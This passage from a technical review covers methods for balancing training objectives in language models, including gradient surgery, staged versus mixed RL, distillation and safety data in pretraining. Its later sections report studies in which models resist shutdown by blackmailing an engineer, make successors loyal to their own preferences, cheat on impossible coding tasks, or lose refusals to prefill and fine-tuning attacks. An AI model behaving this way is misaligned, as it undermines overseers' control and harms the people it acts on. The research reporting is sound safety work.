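The method that Yu and colleagues propose, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other one. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

and does the same for g₂ with the roles swapped. In the example, the Python gradient becomes (0.64, 0.48) and the refusal gradient becomes (0, 4). Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

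CAGrad, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, instead considers all updates within a set distance of the average gradient and picks the one that does the most for whichever task benefits least. The distance is c times the average gradient's length, where c is between 0 and 1, and c = 0 is ordinary training. In the example, the Python loss stops rising only when c exceeds about 0.45.

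The table shows the change in each loss per unit of step size. The CAGrad update is doubled to put it on the same scale as the sum.

| Method | Update gradient | Python loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | +2 | −22 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.64 | −16 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.24, 4) | −0.24 | −15.3 |

PCGrad and CAGrad both turn the trade-off between Python and refusals into a small gain for Python and a smaller gain for refusals. With two convex losses, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, which may be a worse solution. CAGrad with c below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss, which ordinary training also moves toward, so any benefit from CAGrad must come from the path it takes or from which stationary point it reaches. On a two-weight test problem with steep valleys,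 ordinary training got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad and PCGrad reached the trade-off frontier from all five.

However, both updates in the table are weighted sums of the original gradients. PCGrad's is 4 times the Python gradient plus 1.12 times the refusal gradient, and CAGrad's is 3.24 times the Python gradient plus the refusal gradient. A developer could also have lowered both losses by giving the Python loss a fixed weight between 3 and 8 times that of the refusal loss. PCGrad and CAGrad recompute the weights at every step, so their advantage over fixed weights depends on how much the best weights change during training.

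### Fixed weights as a baseline

Two studies from 2022 suggested that recomputing the weights gains very little. In one, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, expecting strong interference because the two languages are so different. They traced a frontier with fixed weights by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, and then trained models with PCGrad and four other specialized methods. All five methods landed on that frontier. The weights that PCGrad and three of the other methods implicitly assigned barely changed in most runs.

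Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added the losses with equal weight and used standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. No specialized method consistently beat this baseline, either on supervised tasks or in reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that specialized methods had looked better in earlier papers partly because those methods reduce overfitting, which the standard protections can do with less computation.

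The other explanation was poor tuning of the baselines. Xin and colleagues simulated experimenters who each try only three widely spaced learning rates. The results varied six to seven times as much as when only the random seed changed and the learning rate stayed at its best value. An experimenter who tests a new method with several seeds but a coarse search over learning rates could therefore easily mistake lucky tuning for an improvement.

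The specialized methods are also slow because many of them need a separate gradient for each task. On the translation models, this cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. With ordinary training, a model with four times as many layers ran at 5.5 steps per second and was better at both languages. This fits the earlier finding that training a model without spare capacity involves a tradeoff between tasks, whichever recipe the developer uses. Changing the task weights only trades performance on one task for performance on another, while a larger network can improve on all of them.

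### Preference training reopens the question

Neither 2022 study included CAGrad in its main comparisons, and neither involved preference training, where objectives often conflict over the same response. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of CAGrad to preference training of language models, with one DPO loss per objective. The developer chooses a weight for each objective, and the method, RACO, adds a correction to the weighted gradient.

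The RACO paper reports that CAGrad's correction can put too much emphasis on the objective the developer cares less about, so RACO caps each objective's coefficient in the correction at its assigned weight. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7. The cap cuts the 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves the 0.3 unchanged, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

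Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries that were both good and short. People preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 training examples, so the two objectives often conflicted. The experiment used five settings of the weights on the two objectives and compared RACO with a plain weighted sum and with AMoPO, a method that adjusts the weights during training. RACO had the best trade-off frontier between quality and conciseness on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, Llama improved in quality under all three methods, but only RACO also made its summaries more concise.

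RACO's advantage was less consistent when the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. When the two had equal weights, a judge model instructed to put harmlessness first preferred RACO's responses in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other methods on some models but much more helpful.

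These results are the best recent evidence that correcting gradients can beat a weighted sum, but they don't overturn the 2022 findings. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that RACO can only settle at a critical point of the same weighted loss that the plain sum minimizes. Its advantage must therefore come from the path training takes, which matters more in a brief fine-tuning run than in the long runs of the translation experiments. They also tuned c, a setting the plain sum doesn't have, separately for different models, using values from 0.4 to 0.8. The translation results, which favor fixed weights, are more relevant to a goal that is in the loss throughout pretraining.

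A developer can check how much two objectives conflict before choosing a method. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scores the same responses with two reward models and counts how often the models rank a pair in the same order. Chance would produce 50% agreement, and lower values mean that improving one objective usually worsens the other. The reward models systematically disagreed on dialogue. On summaries of Reddit posts they agreed about half the time, and there the paper's method produced nearly identical responses whatever weights the user chose. Chen, Li and colleagues also used Reddit summaries, but with length as one of the objectives, so the amount of conflict depends on the goals as well as the data.

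This test wouldn't detect every kind of interference. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict on a single prompt, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and no change to the gradients will produce an answer that fully satisfies both. Refusing harmful requests and writing Python involve different prompts, so an ideal model could do both perfectly. They interfere only because they share weights, so more capacity or a better training schedule can help.

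### When one task has far less data

A new goal usually comes with much less data than pretraining, and Xin and colleagues found a hint that this difference matters. When they replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had about 610,000 examples compared with 40.9 million for French, fixed weights of about 30% and 70% gave the best results on held-out text. The specialized methods weighted the two languages almost equally and did significantly worse.

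Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, then found a training schedule that went beyond the fixed-weight frontier. They trained on French alone for 400,000 steps, restarted the learning-rate schedule, and trained on a mixture of French and Romanian for another 50,000. They compared this with mixing the two languages throughout, for the same total number of steps, at nine fixed shares of Romanian from 10% to 90%.

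The two-stage models translated into Romanian better than any model trained on a fixed mixture. Choi and colleagues say that French was not completely sacrificed, so the schedule extended the frontier at the Romanian end instead of improving both languages everywhere. They saw the same pattern with Hindi, which had about 314,000 examples.

They give two reasons for the improvement. Learning French first gives the model a better starting point for Romanian, because some of what it learns carries over. A short second stage can also use a high share of Romanian without repeating the Romanian data too often. Choi and colleagues found that the model learns more per example when that share is high, until it begins to overfit.

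The number of passes through the Romanian data shows how large the second effect is. Each batch held 1,024 examples. The best fixed mixture for Romanian was 40% Romanian and made about 300 passes over 450,000 steps. The best two-stage run used 50% Romanian for only 50,000 steps, or about 42 passes. Even the fixed mixture with the least Romanian, 10%, made about 75 passes. A developer can't avoid the overfitting by stopping a fixed mixture early, because French still needs the remaining steps.

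Choi and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Neither restarting the learning-rate schedule in the middle of a fixed mixture nor using stronger dropout reproduced the gain. Fine-tuning on Romanian alone made the model forget French and left it worse at Romanian than a model fine-tuned on both. The schedule didn't help when both tasks were large, as with French and Chinese. In that case, performance in each language depended on how many examples of it the model was trained on.

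The schedule also worked at a larger scale. Choi and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to fill in missing text in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic. English had almost 17,000 times as much text as Gaelic. Their sampling rule raised Gaelic from about 0.006% of the text to roughly 4% of the training examples. Training on English first and then on all five languages gave the best results in four of them, with a slight gain in English. But when they fixed the total number of steps for a smaller model, a longer English-only stage helped the three languages with the least text and hurt English and Hindi. English had less time to recover from the restart, and Hindi had enough data that it needed more training.

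The winning schedule ended in joint training, which makes it post-hoc training with replay in this report's terms. It beat both joint training from the start and fine-tuning without old data. It had no drift penalty, so the experiment can't show whether an anchored model would have kept its French equally well. The result also depends on the small dataset being hard to enlarge. A developer who can generate millions of varied refusals is closer to the French and Chinese case, where the order of training made no difference.

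Earlier evidence comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020), in which Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues trained Google's T5 language model on unlabeled text and many labeled tasks, such as translation and question answering, in a single run. They compared this with pretraining on unlabeled text and then fine-tuning on the individual tasks. The single run did worse on most tasks under all the mixing rules they tried, but adding a fine-tuning stage afterward largely closed the gap. However, the fine-tuned models could specialize without keeping their other abilities, while the jointly trained model had to do every task. The comparison therefore measures how well each recipe teaches a new task, and is weak evidence of how well it preserves existing abilities.

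### Supervised and preference losses after pretraining

Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, so the second stage can undo what the model learned in the first. Fernando and colleagues argue that the drift penalty in preference training doesn't prevent this, because it applies to prompts from the preference dataset, which differ from those in the supervised data. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with InstructGPT. When preference training comes first, the supervised stage normally has no drift penalty.

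Fernando and colleagues prove that on some datasets, training on the two objectives one after the other keeps the weighted sum of their losses above its minimum by a constant amount, however long each stage runs. Training on both together converges to the minimum. The proof treats the model as a softmax over fixed features, which matches a language model in which only the last layer is trainable. It also shows only that such datasets exist, so it doesn't establish that sequential training fails on typical ones.

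Computing both losses at every step takes more memory and time. Fernando and colleagues therefore propose ALRIGHT, which picks one loss at random for each step, choosing the preference loss with probability λ. On average this gives the same update as the weighted sum. Another version, MAXRIGHT, picks the loss with the larger weighted gap between its current value and the best value it could reach if trained alone.

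They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B, training only low-rank adapters. The preference data came from human ratings of assistant responses, and the supervised data was a set of instructions with answers from GPT-4. For the sequential models, they split training between the two losses in the same proportions as λ. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to the one in the preference dataset, and the trained model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

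| Method | Win rate: λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | MMLU: λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Weighted sum | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

Training on both losses together raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points over training on them in sequence. MMLU changed much less, from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.8, and sequential training did better in three of the nine comparisons. So combining the losses protected what the model had learned in post-training, but there is little evidence here that it also protected knowledge from pretraining. Training on a weighted sum of the losses took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while the alternating methods added very little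 time.

The baseline is weak, though, because Fernando and colleagues gave the supervised stage no drift penalty and didn't replay preference data during it. As the previous section explained, a lower learning rate or training on the model's own responses might also have preserved much of the first stage. ALRIGHT in effect replays the preference data throughout the supervised stage. The results are strong evidence that this works better than ignoring the old data, but Fernando and colleagues didn't compare joint training with well-anchored sequential training.

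### One mixed stage or several

Developers of large models face the same choice with RL, and two of them chose opposite approaches in December 2025. Both had to combine training for mathematics, coding, tool use and general helpfulness, which have different kinds of reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had already reported mixing objectives, in a second RL stage that added together rewards for correct reasoning, for helpful and harmless answers, and for keeping to one language. But the general instruction data and the preference rewards entered only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. They were added late because longer training on the preference rewards could teach the model to exploit errors in the reward model, not because of gradient conflict.

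*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a more thorough mixture. DeepSeek first used RL to train separate specialists from the same base model, in areas including mathematics, programming and search. The specialists generated training data for a single general model, which performed only slightly worse than each specialist in its own area. A final RL stage then trained the general model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. DeepSeek says it used one mixed stage because this balances the areas and avoids the catastrophic forgetting that often comes with successive stages.

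This stage combined joint training with an anchor, a KL penalty toward a reference policy. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by area, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none could work better. This fits the earlier calculation of the penalty's ceiling, since the penalty does the most harm where the starting model is often wrong and the reward is reliable.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in successive stages, first on human preferences, then on following instructions exactly, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. They separated the stages in large part for practical reasons. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, while checking code means running it, so in a mixed batch the fast tasks have to wait for the slow ones. Separate stages also let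 the developer choose the response length and learning rate for each area.

Wang and colleagues report that later stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones and sometimes raised them, which they attribute to RL being resistant to forgetting. The final results are consistent with this. After all five stages, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.9 points higher on ArenaHard, a test of general response quality, and 0.7 points higher on MMLU than it had before RL. Preference training came first, so anything it contributed to the ArenaHard gain had to last through four later stages.

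Neither report settles which approach is better. Wang and colleagues compare their models with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, which used mixed RL, but those models also differ in their data and in some cases their size. A direct test would train the same starting model on the same prompts and rewards, once mixed and once in stages, with each version tuned separately.

Some training recipes combine the two approaches. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes CompassMax-V3-Thinking, which learned reasoning in one RL phase and then e-commerce, tool use and general questions in another. The second phase kept the medium and hard prompts from the first to prevent forgetting, which makes it a staged recipe with replay. NVIDIA changed its recipe within months. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), one of the stages is itself a mixture of tool use, scientific reasoning and response format. It is followed by a new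 stage that combines specialists into one model, which is intended to reduce the loss of performance. Preference training has moved from the start of the sequence to just after this new stage.

### Merging specialists

By the middle of 2026, combining specialists had become a common alternative to both mixed and successive RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced its mixed RL stage entirely with this method, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds it to NVIDIA's RL stages. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) uses it for a model small enough to run on a phone, explaining that mixed RL has to reconcile updates that may compete, and that with successive stages the final model may depend on their order.

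The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer copies one model several times and trains each copy with RL in a single area, so the updates for mathematics never meet the updates for coding. A student model then answers prompts from all the areas. For each prompt, the program chooses the specialist for that area, which gives its own probability for every token the student wrote. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's. With d standing for the area a prompt x comes from, the loss is

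KL( π_student(· | x) ‖ π_d(· | x) ), averaged over prompts from all areas.

This is the usual RL drift penalty with a different reference policy for each area. A penalty toward a mathematics specialist pulls the student toward the improved answers, so the ceiling on ordinary anchors no longer applies in the same way. The student also trains on its own responses, and specialists that start from the same model should be fairly close to it. Both features were associated with less forgetting in the experiments on RL and SFT.

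The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the version closest to the refusal example. Its developers trained one specialist model for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then distilled both into one student. This let them train and test safety without worrying about its effect on coding until the final stage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten such specialists.

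Developers could also average the specialists' weights, which takes almost no computation. But *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that averaging, like supervised fine-tuning on one area after another, often produces a "see-saw effect", in which improving one area makes another worse. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses averaging only to create the student's starting point, which makes the student more similar to its teachers before distillation begins.

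Distillation postpones interference to a stage where every area has the same kind of loss and a known target. It doesn't remove the interference, because the student still has to fit all the specialists into one set of weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. No single stopping point suited every ability, so the team split the process into two stages.

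Abilities that no specialist covers have no teacher, so distillation can erode them just as fine-tuning can. For the Super model, NVIDIA used a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint as the teacher on prompts that exercise these abilities. In the second stage, this copy supplied 10% of the training, and four specialists supplied the rest. The copy is an ordinary anchor, but it applies to prompts chosen for the abilities it is meant to protect. *Branch and Consolidate* uses a frozen copy in the same way. *Motif 3* (2026) distilled seven specialists into one model without a penalty toward a reference policy, so the student's uncovered abilities depended on whatever they shared with the seven areas.

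## Putting the new goal into pretraining

Most of the joint training in the previous section started from a finished model. A developer can also start earlier, by putting the refusals into the pretraining text. This could preserve old abilities better, because later training would have less to change. In most experiments, early data worked better than none, especially for specialist skills. For safety, data added near the end of pretraining often works about as well as data added from the start. Hardly any study tested a model that received the same amount of relevant data only late in training.

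### Labeling bad text instead of deleting it

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested five ways of using feedback throughout pretraining. The most successful was conditional training, which keeps offensive text in the corpus but labels it:

1. A program splits each document into sentences.
2. A classifier estimates how likely each sentence is to be toxic.
3. The program puts a "good" marker before every sentence that passes a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest.
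4. The model trains on the marked text with the ordinary prediction loss.
5. To generate text, the developer starts the model off with a "good" marker.

The model still learns from toxic sentences, but it learns to predict them after the bad marker. In the idealized setting of the second section, its output after a good marker follows the original distribution, conditioned on being acceptable. Anchored fine-tuning has the same optimum in the limiting case where the reward rules out toxic text, so any difference between the two methods in that case must come from training.

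Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 passages from each of their 124-million-parameter models and used the classifier to score the passages for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The same classifier had labeled the training data, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to produce toxic text that the classifier misses.

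Conditional training mostly preserved the models' general abilities. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, conditionally trained models did slightly better than ordinary ones. But when the goal was to write Python code that followed a style guide, they did worse than ordinary models on a programming test. Deleting the worst documents also made the output cleaner, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. The study used distance from GPT-3 as a rough measure of lost general ability.

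Feedback throughout pretraining gave better scores on all three tasks than fine-tuning with feedback for the last 50% or 10% of the tokens. When the goal was to avoid leaking personal information, the model leaked 0.0013 details per character with feedback throughout, 0.0018 after the longer fine-tuning and 0.0023 after the shorter one. The model trained with feedback throughout also held up better against adversarial prompts. It leaked as much after ten rounds of attack as a fine-tuned model did after one.

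The fine-tuned models had no drift penalty, but they trained on the same batches of general text that the other models saw at that point. This amounts to full replay, so a missing anchor probably doesn't explain the gap. The amount of feedback more likely explains it. The gap widened as the share of tokens with feedback shrank, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback. The experiment is good evidence that more feedback helps, but weaker evidence that the same amount of feedback helps more when given early.

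### Specialist skills and small datasets

The clearest evidence that early data protects old abilities comes from the experiment described in the first section, which added chemistry text, symbolic music or mathematical proofs to pretraining. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, drawing between 0% and 5% from one specialist dataset of 300 million tokens. At 5%, pretraining went through the dataset about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same dataset, so the experiment compares early exposure plus fine-tuning with fine-tuning alone.

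| Specialist text | Reduction in loss on held-out specialist text | Saving in pretraining tokens at equal loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

Before fine-tuning, models pretrained with and without specialist text predicted general web text about equally well. During fine-tuning, a model that had never seen symbolic music had more to learn, and its loss on web text rose more. Early exposure therefore reduced the forgetting of general knowledge by leaving less to learn during fine-tuning.

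Including the music in pretraining also reduced overfitting. In pretraining, each page of music is batched almost entirely with other text, which keeps the model from memorizing it, whereas fine-tuning uses only music. Even a model that had already trained on the music 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than one training on it for the first time.

The researchers also tested whether replay could replace early exposure by fine-tuning on music with 0%, 10% or 20% general text mixed in. Early exposure gave a lower loss on held-out music at every replay rate, and early exposure without replay clearly beat late training with 10% replay. But this comparison reported only how well the models learned music. Replay mainly protects general knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether a model with replay or a drift penalty would have kept its old abilities just as well.

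Early exposure helped more when the new material was less familiar to the model. In a separate test with English-to-Japanese translation, it lowered the loss by about 2% when a tenth of the general text was Japanese, and by about 5% when almost none was.

With small datasets, early exposure could do harm. The researchers cut the music dataset to 30 million and 3 million tokens. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure still helped at both sizes. By 120 billion tokens the benefit was shrinking, and in some runs it became negative. They modeled the loss on held-out specialist text after T tokens of pretraining as

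loss(T) = A · T^(−a) + C + B · T^g.

The first two terms are the training loss, which falls as training continues. The last is the gap between training loss and held-out loss, which grows as the model rereads the same text. Setting the derivative to zero puts the lowest loss at

T* = ( aA / gB )^(1/(a+g)).

A larger share of specialist text makes the gap grow faster, so the minimum comes sooner. The formula, fitted on shares of up to 5%, correctly predicted that a model trained with a 10% share would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

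For the 30-million-token dataset, the best schedule was to pretrain on general text for 180 billion tokens and then mix in 1% music for the last 20 billion, which makes about seven passes over the music. Mixing in 0.1% music from the start makes the same number of passes but did worse, so avoiding repetition can't be the only reason that waiting helps. With only 3 million tokens of music, even the late mixture overfitted badly. A company's archive of laboratory notes could well be that small. Examples of refusals are easier to produce in bulk, because a program can generate new ones.

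### Starting safety data early or late

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain the danger. It turned the worst pages into refusal conversations like those in the first section, and inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text. It did all this from the first step of pretraining. Sam and colleagues then varied the starting point, using the same data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and began the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Before that point, the models saw only pages rated safe. A control model saw only safe pages throughout.

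All four models then went through the same chat training, which included examples of refusals, and then one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The last step simulates a customer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens its refusals.

With ordinary sampling, the models that started the interventions at 20% or 60% were the safest before and after chat training. After the mathematics training, the 20% model was the safest. The control model was the least safe of the four before chat training, although its training data contained no harmful pages. A model trained without such material may not recognize a dangerous request.

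The ranking changed with SafeBeam, a search method that uses the special marker. SafeBeam develops several continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half for which the model assigns the highest probability to the harmful-text marker coming next. This requires the model to link the marker reliably to harmful content, and starting at 0% worked best. However, against prompts automatically optimized to break the model's refusals, the models that started at 20% and 60% did best even with SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference against those attacks.

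Sam and colleagues also measured old abilities, as accuracy in percent:

| Interventions start after | Average of seven tests | School mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 36.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Never (safe pages only) | 36.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

Starting early didn't lower the average score. The 0% model's small advantage over the control comes from mathematics and trivia, while the differences on the other five tests nearly cancel out. Sam and colleagues credit the quality of the synthetic text. Another possibility is that the rewritten pages contain facts that the control model never saw. The study had no arm with ordinary, unfiltered pretraining, so it can't show how the safety data affects scores relative to that baseline. Models trained on the safety data from early on were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

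The starting point also determined how much safety data each model saw. A model that started at 0% trained on the modified mixture for 600 billion tokens, and one that started at 60% trained on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that if only quantity mattered, the earliest start would always have worked best, which it didn't. This is a fair answer to the claim that more safety data is always better, but it doesn't separate timing from quantity, because a moderate amount might be best whenever the model sees it. The previous section's translation models, which learned French before adding Romanian, give some independent support for learning general material first.

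### Why safe pages aren't enough

Li and colleagues, who insert safety verdicts into the training text, built an artificial world of drugs and symptoms to show how a model can learn something dangerous from harmless pages. A page might include the fact that drug B leads to heart failure, which a doctor needs to know. The forbidden question is the reverse, where someone asks which drug causes heart failure in order to hurt a person. A model trained only on statements like the one about drug B may still be able to answer that question.

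In one experiment, researchers removed every statement of the forbidden kind, trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse. When an attacker supplied the opening words of an answer, the model gave the forbidden information 31% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43% of the time. Rewriting the forbidden statements as warnings raised these rates to 43% and 62%, respectively. Of the three approaches, only removing everything about dangerous outcomes brought both rates close to zero, but it also removed knowledge the developer wanted to keep, and accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

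With the verdicts, the model answered 75% of the legitimate questions correctly, and the two attack rates were 8% and 2%. In the version for real text, a small classifier reads each passage of about 100 words, and a program writes "safe" or "unsafe" after it, with a category for the danger. The end-of-document marker follows any unsafe verdict. The model learns to label its own text at regular intervals and to stop writing if the label is "unsafe".

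Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model was trained on verdicts in both pretraining and chat training, and another in chat training only. This is close to a comparison of early and late training, although the first model was again trained on far more verdicts. It recognized 91% of unsafe responses, against 80% for the late-only model, but also raised slightly more false alarms. Both kept checking after harmless fine-tuning. When an attacker fine-tuned them on harmful examples, the late-only model soon stopped checking, while the other mostly continued.

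During these attacks, the developer mixed about 30 of the original chat examples into the attacker's data and changed the input format so that every answer began with a verdict. Without these two protections, the success rate of attacks on the model with early verdicts rose from 0% to 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning. Much of the model's resistance therefore depended on them. A company can require both if it serves the model through its own website, but not if it releases the weights.

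The released model from *Safety Pretraining* did worse than this one. Even with the same 30-example precaution, more than 75% of attacks succeeded after harmful fine-tuning, and more than 60% succeeded when it used SafeBeam. The two models differed in pretraining data and chat training, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between early and late verdicts.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

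The interventions so far concern harmful text of any kind, but Tice and colleagues asked specifically whether being trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly makes models behave worse. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on four versions of the same corpus and gave them scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to its own preferences.

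Other language models wrote the extra documents, which were news stories, research papers, film summaries and similar texts about AI systems facing such choices. They based the documents on one group of test questions and did not use a second group. The documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any chat training.

| Pretraining corpus | Questions behind the documents | Separate questions |
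|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result on the separate questions shows that the model hadn't simply memorized answers. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, and it doesn't require finding nearly every bad one, as filtering does.

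All four models then received identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the aligned documents still made 9% misaligned choices, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. But the post-training data was poorly matched to the test, because its safety examples covered toxic language and requests for dangerous information, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. The model with the aligned documents was also trained on billions of extra tokens about AI systems facing choices like those in the test, while the ordinary one had only the discussion of AI already in web text. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. A fairer test of adding the goal only after pretraining would turn the same scenarios into chat examples and fine-tune the ordinary model on those.

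Their test of timing is more informative because every arm was trained on the same kind of documents. When the documents were added throughout training, the model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. The rate was 15.2% when they were added only in a last stage, which mixed 500 million tokens of documents with 500 million tokens of replayed text. That was less than a tenth of the document tokens used in the full version. Before post-training, the late versions changed the model's choices even more than the full one did. Adding the documents late therefore gave most of the benefit without repeating the pretraining run.

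The late versions also did less damage to old abilities overall:

| Aligned documents added | Average of seven tests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Easy science (ARC Easy) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 |
| Throughout | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 |
| Last tenth of training | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 |
| Last 1 billion tokens | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 |

Tice and colleagues describe the average loss of 2 to 4 points as minor. But the full version fell 11 points in science and physical common sense, and both late versions fell 6 points in general knowledge. Each arm had only one training run, so some of this could be chance. Tice and colleagues also note that the original corpus had been tuned to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores. Still, a developer whose main concern is preservation shouldn't assume that the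 intervention leaves capabilities intact.

### Tests beyond multiple choice

A model that picks the right answer from two options may behave differently when it has a task to finish. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy of the model was trained on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, a second on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but no safety training, which could have obscured the documents' effect.

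On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together than in the earlier study. In chat tests, the models trained on the two kinds of document scored similarly, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. The benefit in chat may come from making the subject familiar, however the AI in the story behaves. In tests where the model acts on its own, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether it cheats, the averages didn't differ significantly. Scores on science and programming tests were about the same for all three models.

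Anthropic got better results with other documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on texts about the constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and on stories about AI systems that live up to it. They then gave these models a short stage of chat training, while the comparison model had only the chat training. In the main test, the model works inside a fictional company, finds out that an engineer is about to shut it down, and could blackmail him. Training on the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

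Kutasov and colleagues then continued with RL on harmful requests, and the advantage lasted. OpenAI's effect mostly faded, possibly because its RL rewarded only correct answers, whereas this RL rewarded harmless behavior. Another difference is that Anthropic's documents described reasons and character at length, while OpenAI's were short fictional scenarios borrowed from another study.

But the same work also contains some of the best evidence for late training. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it resists temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%. They matched that result with just 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, in which a user describes a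 moral dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These figures come from a different test average and a different starting model, so they can't be compared with the 19%. They do show that the results of late training can depend heavily on the content of the data, so a weak result from late-only training may be due more to the examples used than to their timing.

RL can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training data, that persisted under adversarial pressure. Late training therefore isn't always as shallow as advocates of pretraining tend to assume.

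### When later examples point the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much a later training stage can undo. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, whose rules share the work fairly, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other, mixed with an equal amount of general text. They then gave it ordinary chat training and trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which both principles lead to the same choice.

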